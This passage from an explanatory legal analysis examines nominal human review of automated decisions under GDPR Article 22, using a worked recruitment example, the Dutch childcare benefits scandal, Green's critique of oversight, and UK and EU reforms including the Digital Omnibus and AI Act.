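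Some people can carry this burden more easily than others. Sociaal en Cultureel Planbureau's *In contact of uit beeld* (2026) ("In contact or out of sight") reports a representative survey from February 2025, which found that people in the Netherlands with higher education find their way through official channels, while those with the least schooling contact the government less often or even avoid it. The survey covered public bodies, not employers, but people with the least schooling are probably no more confident about challenging a company that has just turned them down.

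Others decide that complaining is pointless. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of social media users by Myers West in which 245 people had chosen not to appeal against a platform's decision. Some did not know how to appeal, and others did not expect a reply.

The reviewer also starts from a refusal that her employer has already sent, whereas a recruiter who decides first can compare applicants who are all still in the running. Reversing the refusal means admitting a mistake and perhaps finding an extra interview slot. She may look for reasons to keep the result without noticing. It would help to show her the application and the applicant's letter before the score, and to choose a reviewer who did not set the cut-off.

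The later reviewer's one real advantage is hearing from the applicant. A recruiter who had read her CV before the decision might also have missed that "guest relations" meant dealing with customers all day.

### How many errors complaints can repair

Suppose an exception applies and 8% of the 7,000 refusals are wrong, the same error rate as the panel found among the labels. Then 560 of the people refused should have gone further. If 1% of those refused complain, the employer receives 70 complaints, and if 30% of these succeed, it reverses 21 refusals. Review therefore corrects at most 21 of the 560 errors, or 3.8%. The share is lower if any of the 21 had been refused correctly, or if the reversal comes after the interviews.

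The result depends far more on how many people complain than on how generous the reviewer is:

| Complaints | Successful complaints | Largest possible share of the 560 errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (1%) | 21 (30%) | 3.8% |
| 70 (1%) | 70 (100%) | 12.5% |
| 350 (5%) | 105 (30%) | 18.8% |
| 700 (10%) | 210 (30%) | 37.5% |

Even the first row is rather optimistic. If the reviewer judges every complaint correctly, 21 of the 560 people whom the software wrongly refused complained (3.8%), compared with 49 of the 6,440 whom it correctly refused (0.8%). The example therefore assumes that people with a good case are about five times as likely to complain, but applicants can hardly tell whether they have a good case without a proper explanation. If both groups complained equally often, only about six of the 70 complaints would concern a real error, and review would correct 1% of the wrongful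 refusals.

The recruiters who hurried through the 3,000 labelled files caught 19% of the wrong labels. This was a poor result, but still five times the 3.8%, because they saw every file.

Neither the 1% nor the 30% comes from real reviews, so an employer should replace both with its own figures. It still needs a random sample of the refusals to estimate the number of errors, because few complaints may mean that the software is accurate or that nobody read the notice, and a high success rate may mean that the software is bad or that only people with obvious cases complained.

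More complaints also mean more work. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's online magazine, warns that human review of algorithmic decisions may be too much for a team of people. If each complaint takes half an hour, 70 complaints take 35 hours. If a fifth of the 7,000 complained, the employer would need 700 hours, not much less than the 817 it would have spent on reading each file for seven minutes. Much of the saving from automatic refusals therefore depends on most people not using their rights.

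### Designing systems that people can contest

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) argues that human review added at the end of the process cannot protect people properly, because they may lack the information they need to use their rights and the reviewer may introduce their own biases. He also finds it unclear whether the right to human intervention covers only decisions made without any human involvement or all decisions that automated processing effectively shapes. He proposes *contestability by design*, which treats the ability to contest a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

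The employer would start this before buying the software. It could let former applicants and employee representatives comment on the criteria, and someone might point out that hotels call customer service "guest relations". Pursuit emphasises this participatory side of Almada's proposal, in which the people most likely to be affected by a system help design it. The employer could also reject any model that cannot produce a usable explanation, and test whether a reviewer can correct a file and reverse a refusal before the interviews end.

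After the launch, the employer could use each successful complaint to look for other applicants with the same problem. Suppose 14 of the 21 successful complaints concern unusual job titles. The employer searches the other refusals for similar titles, has a recruiter read those files, and finds 150 more applicants whom the software wrongly refused. With the original 21, it has now corrected 171 errors, or 31% of the total, although only 70 people complained. The GDPR does not expressly require this search in response to an individual complaint. But an employer that knows why its software fails and leaves the other 150 refusals in place would find it hard to argue that it takes suitable measures to safeguard applicants' rights.

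According to *Designing for Contestation*, Almada would also let third parties seek human intervention. A trade union could then challenge the treatment of career breaks on behalf of all applicants, and it would have better access to evidence than any single applicant. Article 80 of the GDPR already allows certain non-profit organisations to complain on a person's behalf, and member states may let them act without that person's instructions.

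Under this proposal, a system can be easy to contest and still wrongly refuse 560 people. An employer might also use a well-designed complaints form to justify a cut-off it never tested. Designers should therefore also try to reduce the need for complaints, for instance by having recruiters read the applications that score just below 50 before the employer sends any refusals.

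## Assessing the harm when human influence is nominal

Wrong decisions can go uncorrected despite both a hurried review and a complaints procedure, so an employer should work out in advance who would suffer from them. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 35(3)(a) always requires an assessment when a systematic and extensive evaluation of people is "based on automated processing" and the controller uses it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

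### An assessment with or without a human

Unlike Article 22, Article 35(3)(a) does not contain the word "solely". The employer can argue that Article 22 does not apply because its recruiters decide about the 3,000 labelled applications. That argument does not affect Article 35(3)(a), because software produces the scores and the recruiters use them. On the Working Party's reading, the employer needs an impact assessment no matter how many files its recruiters study.

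The ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* takes the same view and adds that an assessment can help an organisation decide whether Article 22 applies. It is sensible to do the assessment before making that decision, because an employer that could skip it by believing its recruiters were meaningfully involved would never have to check that belief.

A firm that scores 20 applicants a year may not be making an "extensive" evaluation, but it could still need an assessment under the general high-risk test. The Working Party drew up nine criteria for that test, including scoring, large-scale processing and innovative technology. According to PANELFIT's *In what cases must I carry out a DPIA?*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, a controller can usually assume that it needs an assessment if its processing meets two of them. A small employer with newly bought scoring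 software might well meet two.

Article 35(7) requires the controller to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures against them. If an employer writes only that "a recruiter decides", it will probably count the recruiter as a measure against every risk. It should instead record what share of the system's wrong labels its recruiters catch.

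### What the applicant loses

Suppose the applicant who scored 54 had three short jobs in four years because she moved twice to care for her father. Her cover letter explains this, but the software counts only the jobs. A recruiter who reads the letter can decide how much the short jobs matter. If the recruiter approves the label without reading the letter, nobody considers the explanation. The employer can't easily fix this with more data, because the next applicant will have a different explanation.

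The recruiter's approval also makes mistakes harder to find. After the review in the example, 210 of the 3,000 applicants still had the wrong result, each with a recruiter's name beside it. A colleague who later opens one of these files will probably assume somebody checked it.

The ICO found recruitment tools that inferred gender or ethnicity from names or application text without an appropriate basis. A recruiter who approves such a tool's output may pass on discrimination without knowing that ethnicity played any part. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that it can stay hidden from both the organisation and the victim. A refused applicant does not see who else was refused.

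Nominal review can also deprive an applicant of the Article 22 safeguards in practice, because an employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions will see no reason to offer those safeguards. The impact assessment should therefore count everyone for whom a recruiter may have simply approved the automated result. In the example, this could be most of the 2,500 people whom recruiters rejected.

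Nominal human involvement can also harm people when the decision is correct. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, Article 22 protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision" and is closely connected with human dignity. An applicant who was rightly rejected can still object that nobody considered her as a person. Three experiments reported in *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'* found that people seem to apply much the same ideas of justice to algorithmic decisions as to human ones. An assessment that counts only errors would miss this harm, and a refusal letter that falsely implies somebody read the application makes it worse.

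### Individual justice and the objection to it

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) presents individual justice as a reason for wanting a human involved even when the software is accurate. Individual justice is the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea.

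A scoring model has to generalise. Suppose two applicants have the same qualifications, experience and one-year gap, and the software gives both a score of 54. One spent the year travelling, while the other ran her late father's shop without pay. More detailed software might distinguish between them, but it would then treat everyone who had run a family shop alike. A human can notice that this applicant dealt with suppliers, debts and angry customers, even if nobody thought to include such experience in the criteria. Geddes (2022) raises a similar concern about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, arguing that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in whole populations and are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

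One objection is that human judgment is biased and inconsistent too. Algorithms might still do better than people, as Zuiderveen Borgesius says, and it matters whether we compare them with real human decisions or ideal ones. His earlier report for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), describes a British medical school that trained a program on its past admissions in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the admissions staff had done so, and bringing back the same staff would not have helped these applicants.

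People also generalise. A recruiter who thinks that running a shop teaches someone to deal with customers is relying on what she knows about other shops, so she probably can't achieve individual justice in the literal sense either. It is easier to defend a weaker version, in which the decision-maker should be able to recognise and act on a relevant reason that nobody anticipated. A good recruiter can do this, although many recruiters don't.

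Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and from fairness or non-discrimination, and asks how an organisation can accommodate all of them when humans and algorithms work together. He also warns that organisations may apply human judgment unevenly. The recruitment example does so in two ways. The 7,000 applicants below the cut-off get no human judgment, and the recruiters in the label-swap test used theirs mostly to reject people.

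The objection therefore weakens the general case for human judgment, but it does not help an employer whose review is nominal. Recruiters who approve nearly every label provide no individual justice, and their occasional arbitrary overrides make the results less consistent.

### Harm beyond the individual case

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues explain in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) that an automated system applies the same decision rules to everyone it affects, so a small bias or error can harm a large part of the population. If one of four recruiters unfairly marks down applicants for career breaks, she does so in 750 files, whereas software with the same bias affects all 10,000 applications, as well as those to every other employer that uses the same version.

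Inconsistency among humans can protect people from this kind of harm. Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her because of a career break. If their recruiters make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten reject her for this reason is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten employers rent the same software and only nominally review its output, the chance is 30%. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the first figure is too low, but the difference would still be large. But the supplier can correct a known fault for every applicant at once, which is much harder with recruiters.

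When such a fault becomes public, the employer's log will show the name of the recruiter who approved each refusal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator of a largely automated system can take the blame in a way that protects the system and its makers. Ben Wagner describes such people as "liable, but not in control". The recruiter had 3.2 minutes a file, did not choose the deadline or the software, and may have had no realistic way to notice that the software penalised career breaks.

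Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may also follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The recruiter can then say that the software recommended the refusal, while the employer says that the recruiter made it, leaving nobody accountable to the applicant. For each risk, an impact assessment should name someone who has the power to prevent it. If the recruiter is the only person named for "systematic undervaluing of career breaks", the employer has found a gap in its controls.

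Nominal review can also weaken people's judgment. A recruiter who spends two years approving the software's labels gets little practice in assessing applications herself. New colleagues who start with the labels may never learn to assess applications, and may come to think that a good applicant is one with a high score. The employer would notice the loss only when it needed these skills, for instance when it had to switch off a faulty system during a recruitment round. Staff can also lose the ability to recognise that the system is faulty. How quickly these skills decline will vary from job to job. The employer can measure the decline by periodically testing staff without the labels, provided it also ran such a test before introducing the software.

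An organisation may not notice these harms because few of them fall on it. The ICO points out that individuals often bear the delays, stress and unfair outcomes when automated decisions go wrong. In some public services, they can't switch to another provider. The ICO also cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. A nominal reviewer may reassure some of these people for a while, but they will trust the organisation less if they find out that the reviewer only approved what the software suggested. Public bodies can face further consequences, because research cited in *Fair governance with humans and machines* found that people's sense of fair procedure affects how legitimate they consider government action and whether they comply with the law.

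### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly demanded large repayments of childcare benefit from thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, used a risk-classification model to select applications for human review. The model was only one part of the scandal, but it is useful here because officials, not the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit.

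Toeslagen used the model from April 2013 to November 2019 for childcare and rent benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how it worked. Staff developed the model from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Every month, before Toeslagen paid the benefits, the model scored each new or changed application from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The highest-scoring applications went to officials, and the number sent depended on how many the staff could handle that month.

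For childcare benefit, the factors in the score included income, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner and how far the childcare was from home. Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Toeslagen had included this indicator partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians, and partly because staff believed that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. It removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

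The officials didn't know the score or why the model had selected an application. They checked whether it met the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. Hiding the score may have protected them from anchoring. But if an official doesn't know that the model selected an application because of the long distance between home and nursery, she can't simply ask the parent about it. She may have to request a wide range of documents, which gives the parent more chances to leave one out.

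Selection for review by an official could have serious consequences. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that Toeslagen wrongly corrected parents' benefits if they did not send documents or if Toeslagen failed to record them properly. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment while an official examined the file, which could cause financial difficulties. The delay seems to have followed from the selection itself, before any official had looked at the case. The selection could therefore be seen as a solely automated decision, even though officials later decided on the benefit.

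The benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) ("Results of the study into the consequences of manual handling"), reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. Some of these corrections may only reflect a missing document, so the high rate does not necessarily show that the model was good at finding errors. People lodged 3,700 objections, which is 4% of all selected applications and about 6% of those that officials corrected. As in the recruitment example, the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

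More than 80,000 people made these applications. About 5,500 of them are officially recognised victims of the benefits scandal. The overlap does not prove that the model caused their losses, and others may have suffered without being recognised. The people with the highest scores were disproportionately likely to have a family income below €20,000, no partner, several children in childcare and no Dutch nationality.

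### What the inquiries found

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens investigated how Toeslagen used nationality in childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households received. In July 2020 it found that the nationality indicator in the model was discriminatory, and unnecessary because less intrusive methods were available. In December 2021 it fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. It based the fine on the GDPR's principles of lawful and fair processing and on the older Dutch data protection act, not on Article 22, so the presence of officials was no defence.

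A parliamentary inquiry reached wider conclusions in February 2024, according to the summary in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. It found that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation. It also found that the authorities had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud, although Toeslagen had built the model to find errors. The finding about indicators conflicts with the ministry's account that Toeslagen used only indicators with predictive value. The ministry did admit that nobody had thought enough about the model's purpose or its results as a whole.

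The agency's study then compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 that Toeslagen had chosen for checks in other ways. It found no sign that officials had treated the applicants selected by the model more harshly. Officials had telephoned somebody about 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. They seldom sent reminders in either group. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for documents, 71 of the 221 selected by the model got a reminder, as did 14 of the 197 in the comparison group.

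This evidence is useful but limited. Agency staff examined the files, although two professors checked the method and results. The comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. The childcare group consisted of people with high benefits, whom Toeslagen also considered high-risk. The study therefore suggests that the officials were about equally strict with both groups, but it did not examine whether their decisions were right.

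### Separating the architecture from the law

The study found no nationality data in the files that officials handled. This is compatible with the regulator's finding of discrimination, because the discrimination took place when the model selected the files, and officials could not correct that by treating the selected families equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two groups of 1,000 families, and one application in five contains an error in each group. The model selects 300 families from the first group and 100 from the second, with the same error rate among those selected. Officials who judge every file correctly will correct 60 applications in the first group and 20 in the second. The other 240 families selected from the first group and 80 from the second will wait even though they did nothing wrong.

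Other harm came from the law and how strictly officials applied it. The Ministerie van Financiën explained that the "hardness" of the system meant a small mistake could greatly affect a family's entitlement. Suppose a mother receives €9,000 in childcare benefit but can't prove that she paid €400 of her own share. If the rules allow a proportionate correction, a careful official can reclaim a modest amount. If the rules remove the whole entitlement, the official has to reclaim €9,000, however well she understands the mother's situation.

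| Harm | Main source | What an official could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| More checks on poorer, single and non-Dutch applicants | Architecture | Almost nothing from within a single file |
| Payments delayed for months | Architecture and lack of staff | Work faster or release the payment, if allowed |
| Benefits cut because a document was missing | Procedure | Telephone, send a reminder, search for the document |
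| A large repayment for a small mistake | Law and policy | Little, unless the rules allow a smaller correction |

The model therefore largely determined who was at risk, while law and policy determined how badly a mistake could hurt them. The share of the harm each caused is unknown, because the study did not assess whether individual corrections were justified. Better human review of the model's selections would not have been enough, because families selected without the model faced similar treatment. Officials also needed rules that let them respond proportionately.

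Officials' mistakes could also have affected later selections, because Toeslagen updated the model with cases that officials had already handled, including cases the model had selected. If an official reduced a benefit because her own department had lost a document, the case could become another example of an "incorrect" application. Toeslagen also used randomly selected applications, which would have limited this effect.

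An impact assessment could have identified several of these problems, but Toeslagen did not adopt one for the model until March 2021, sixteen months after it last used the model. It had formally shut the model down in July 2020 because the model did not meet the GDPR's requirements, including the requirement to describe the privacy risks adequately.

### Matching human influence to the risk

Under Recital 76, a controller should judge risk by its likelihood and severity. Orwat and colleagues argue that quantifying risks to fundamental rights, adding them together and deciding which level is acceptable all require value judgments. No formula can establish whether it is worse to delay 1,000 families' benefits by a month or to stop one family's benefit wrongly for a year. An employer or public body that combines everything into a single score hides these judgments. It should describe the possible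 harms separately and explain why it accepts the risks that remain.

The severity of the possible harm should determine how thoroughly a human examines each case. If somebody could lose her home because of a mistake, the official should know why the system selected her, hear her explanation and have the power to choose a milder response. Reversibility should determine when the human acts, because reviewing a decision after it takes effect is of little use if nobody can undo the harm. As the number of people affected grows, the organisation also needs checks on groups of cases and somebody with the authority to stop the system.

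| Decision | Severity and reversibility | Human influence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the order in which recruiters read files | Minor if they read every file properly; easy to change | No review of each position, but checks for patterns |
| Refusing a job application | Serious; hard to reverse once the interviews are over | Someone reads the application while slots are still available |
| Delaying a family's first benefit payment | Serious for a family without savings; later payment repairs only part of the harm | An official can release the money, with a short deadline |
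| Reclaiming a year's childcare benefit | Very serious; repaying the money does not undo every consequence | An official hears the parent first and can reduce the amount |

A large number of cases does not justify less human influence over each one. Toeslagen selected only as many applications as its staff could handle, but many families still waited for months. Before an employer in a similar position decides how many people the software may affect, it should calculate how many careful reviews its recruiters can complete.

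Under Article 36, if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the employer's measures, the employer must consult the data protection authority before it begins processing the data. It can't avoid this by counting a review as a safeguard when that review caught only 19% of the errors in the employer's own test.

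## Choosing between a human decision and an openly automated one

An employer whose recruiters catch only 19% of the software's errors has two lawful options. It can give the recruiters the time and information to decide properly, which takes their decisions outside Article 22. Or it can admit that the software decides, rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) and offer the safeguards that come with it. Letting the recruiters continue to approve the software's output without proper review, while claiming that they decide, would cost less but is unlawful.

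### What each route costs

The table compares the three arrangements for the 3,000 labelled applications, of which the software would reject 2,520. As before, the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Staff time | What Article 22 requires | What a rejected applicant believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters spend seven minutes on each file | 350 hours | Nothing, if their involvement is real | A person decided, which is true |
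| Software decides openly, and 5% of those rejected ask for a half-hour review | 63 hours | An exception and safeguards, including human review | Software decided, which is true |
| Recruiters click after 20 seconds | 17 hours | The same as for open automation, but the employer ignores it | A person decided, which is false |

Nominal review takes the least time, but it saves only 46 hours compared with open automation. If 1% of the rejected applicants asked for a review instead of 5%, open automation would take 13 hours, less than nominal review. The main attraction of nominal review is therefore legal. An employer that automates openly has to show that an exception applies, and if a court disagrees, all its refusals were unlawful. It has also told 2,520 people that software rejected them and how to object, whereas an employer that pretends its recruiters decided has told applicants nothing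 that would prompt a complaint.

Employers are most tempted to pretend that a human makes the decisions when the GDPR's exceptions for automated decisions are hardest to use. An employer that can't show that automation is necessary, and whose applicants can't freely consent, has no lawful way to automate its decisions openly. It must then pay for 350 hours of reading, stop using the labels, or pretend that a human decides.

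Adding a recruiter leaves the liability with the employer. The employer is the controller in all three arrangements, so a regulator would fine the employer, and an applicant would normally claim compensation from it under Article 82. Anti-discrimination law also applies whether a person or a program refused the applicant. If a person really makes the decisions, though, the employer is exposed under Article 22 only for the files in which it can't prove that anybody was involved.

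For a purely financial calculation, suppose an hour of a recruiter's time costs €40. Nominal review then saves about €13,300 compared with careful reading. A fine deters the employer only if

probability of being fined × size of the fine > amount saved.

At a probability of 1%, the fine would have to exceed €1.33 million, which seems unlikely for a medium-sized employer and a single recruitment round. At 20%, €67,000 would be enough. Regulators can raise the probability with fairly little effort by asking for time stamps, because the log the employer keeps to prove human involvement also shows the 20 seconds. The calculation leaves out compensation, damage to the employer's reputation and the value of choosing better staff.

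Human review can become nominal without anyone intending it. An employer might plan 350 hours to review 3,000 files and do the job properly, then receive 9,000 files the following year with the same staff. Each file now gets 2.3 minutes instead of 7, but the impact assessment still describes the first year's review.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green's objection goes beyond the problem of cheap reviewers, because he thinks lawmakers have based their rules on an assumption about people that the evidence does not support. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He defines oversight as a person's judgment when the algorithm produces a particular output, such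 as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

He found three approaches, which he ranks by how much they demand. The least demanding restricts decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. The next requires that officials keep their discretion to depart from the machine's output. The most demanding requires "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law, for example, allows some government uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions are subject to meaningful human review.

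Green's argument has two steps. He first concludes from empirical research that people cannot reliably perform any of the functions these policies assign to them. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight protects anyone, and when they referred to studies of how people use algorithms, they usually expressed doubts about oversight. He finds this striking because governments often defend the algorithms as "evidence-based".

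The second step concerns the effects of relying on a safeguard that does not work. An agency can introduce a tool with known faults by promising that an official will check its output, and this promise reduces the pressure to fix or abandon the tool. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. On this view, an ineffective overseer is worse than none, because without one the agency would have had to defend the tool on its merits.

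Green proposes *institutional oversight* of government algorithms, rather than a ban or unsupervised use. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, with or without human oversight. Second, the agency would have to publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

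In the recruitment example, the first stage would have stopped the employer before the launch. Testing the review with errors planted in closed files would have shown that recruiters corrected one wrong label in five, so the employer would have had to improve the review or stop claiming that it protected anyone.

### Better oversight, and a person who answers

One reply to Green is that many of the failures he describes come from badly designed work. The Polish counsellors almost never changed the automated result, but the American call screeners, who worked under different conditions, overrode most of the wrong risk scores. If conditions make so much difference, lawmakers could prescribe them instead of removing the human from the decision.

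This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it is consistent with most of Green's argument. He asks for evidence that a particular form of oversight works, and an agency with results like the call screeners' could provide it. The disagreement is about what to assume without evidence. Most of the laws in his survey assume that human oversight helps, whereas Green would make the agency prove it.

His standard is hard to apply before launch, because an agency cannot yet observe ordinary working conditions, and officials in a trial probably read more carefully than they will in the second year. Approval before launch would need to expire or depend on later results. The standard is also unbalanced, because it requires an agency to justify using an algorithm but not relying on unaided officials, who may be slow, inconsistent or prejudiced.

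The other reply is that a human decision-maker is valuable even when she doesn't improve accuracy, because the person affected can speak to her and expect reasons. Green himself accepts the individual justice argument for decisions that involve ethical and contextual analysis. A family that loses a benefit may reasonably want an official who takes responsibility for the decision, explains it, and can change her mind.

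However, an official can only answer for a decision she controlled. If she had 20 seconds and a pre-filled form, the family can blame her because her name is on the letter, but she can't explain the decision to them. The argument from answerability therefore supports careful human decisions but not nominal ones.

Green's proposal fits private employers less well, because no elected body approves the software they use to choose staff, and Article 35 of the GDPR does not oblige them to publish their impact assessments. Article 35 does require them, where appropriate, to seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. An employer could use that provision to show the works council its test results before buying the software, which would be a modest private version of Green's second stage.

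### The United Kingdom permits more automation

Lawmakers can also weaken the incentive to pretend that a human made a decision by making it easier to automate decisions openly. The United Kingdom did this through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came into force on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement ...". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The article does not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. The ICO tries to explain this in its draft guidance.

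The larger change is that a controller no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate most significant decisions. A British employer could rely on its legitimate interests to let software reject the 7,000 applicants below the cut-off, provided the applicants' interests did not outweigh its own. Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for special categories of data, such as health data. It also bars controllers from automating a significant decision if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that covers purposes such as preventing crime and does not require weighing the two sides' interests.

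Under Article 22C, the employer must give people information about the automated decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This is clearer than the EU's rule in one respect, because the information must be about decisions "taken". A privacy notice that an applicant saw weeks earlier does not obviously count, so a British employer would be wise to include the information in the refusal e-mail.

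The case for the reform is that it lets organisations be honest about automating decisions. An employer that admits to automation no longer risks having every refusal declared unlawful because a court thinks its recruiters could have read the files. It therefore has less reason to hire someone merely to click through the system's decisions. The new rule also covers decisions for which prior human review would waste everyone's time.

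However, the reform replaces automatic protection with protection that people have to request, and most wrongly rejected applicants will probably not request it, even with better notices. Employers also still have an incentive to pretend that a human is meaningfully involved, because claiming this lets them avoid the notices and reviews.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement. The minister could state that approving a list without opening the files is never enough, or could accept a fairly brief look in order to help employers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations.

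### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed a smaller change on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposed wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February working document from discussions among the member states' governments. Article 22(1) currently gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. It would instead say that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only under the listed conditions. The conditions would still be contract, law and explicit consent, and the safeguards would remain.

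This change of form matters less than it seems, because the CJEU already treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, and a rule that allows something "only where" conditions are met also prohibits it otherwise. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Commission gave "greater legal certainty" as its reason in the accompanying recital. A company would not have to show that only a machine could take the decision, though it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions.

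People granted loans and hired staff long before computers, so if automation counted as unnecessary whenever a human could make the decision, the exception for automated decisions necessary for a contract would never apply. The Working Party avoided that result by asking whether human handling was practically possible, but under that test a company with 10,000 applications has to guess how a court would rule.

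But the proposed wording removes the comparison with human decision-making, which is the main limit on the exception. The four recruiters in the example could read the 7,000 unseen files in about seven weeks, and at present an applicant can argue that this makes automation unnecessary. Under the Commission's wording, that argument would fail because the employer would compare its software only with other software. An applicant might then struggle to name any hiring decision that the exception did not cover.

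European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 50 organisations, opposed the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's main safeguards against harmful automated decision-making and says the proposal weakens it. In Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles »* ("One gets the impression that the Commission listens more to those who break the rules"), an EDRi adviser made the wider objection that the Commission had never really shown that the problems came from the legislation rather than from a failure to apply it.

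EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, welcomed the February text because the changes to the structure of Article 22 "appear to have been removed". But a later compromise text by the Council of the EU (2026), for a meeting on 27 May, again contained amendments to Article 22. It appears to restore the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions while keeping the substance of the Commission's point about contracts. According to its recital, the fact that a human could also decide "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing".

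The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. The May wording on Article 22 may differ from that final position, since European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* reports that another disputed clause, on using personal data for AI, moved into and out of the articles between February and October. Two summaries of the position, Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, describe the main GDPR changes without mentioning automated decisions, so they do not show which version of Article 22 the governments chose.

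The European Parliament has to agree too. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft report that largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decision-making, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). When the Council announced its position in October, The Brussels Times reported that negotiations would begin once the Parliament had agreed on its own.

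In December 2026 the amendment is therefore still a proposal, and the original Article 22 applies. An employer that designs its recruitment around the Commission's wording would be relying on a rule that may never take effect. Debate about the amendment's effects also continues. In mid-November, Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* ("Planned changes to the GDPR"), reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Omnibus would weaken workers' data protection rights.

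### The AI Act requires oversight either way

The part of the Omnibus package that deals with the EU AI Act moved much faster. It was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

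From then on, two articles will govern human oversight of these systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, in this case the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

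In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules does not rule out a solely automated decision under the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR may therefore still apply to an employer that complies with both oversight articles.

In the recruitment example, suppose a trained manager monitors the software's error reports, checks every week whether it rejects unusually many women, and has the authority to switch it off. This could be useful oversight, and depending on the risks it might satisfy the AI Act. But she has not looked at any of the 7,000 applications below the cut-off, so those refusals are still solely automated.

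The same can be true when someone opens every file. A recruiter with 20 seconds for each may have an override button and the training to use it but still contribute nothing to the result. On Laux and Ruschemeier's strict reading of the SCHUFA judgment, even a reviewer with real powers might not be enough.

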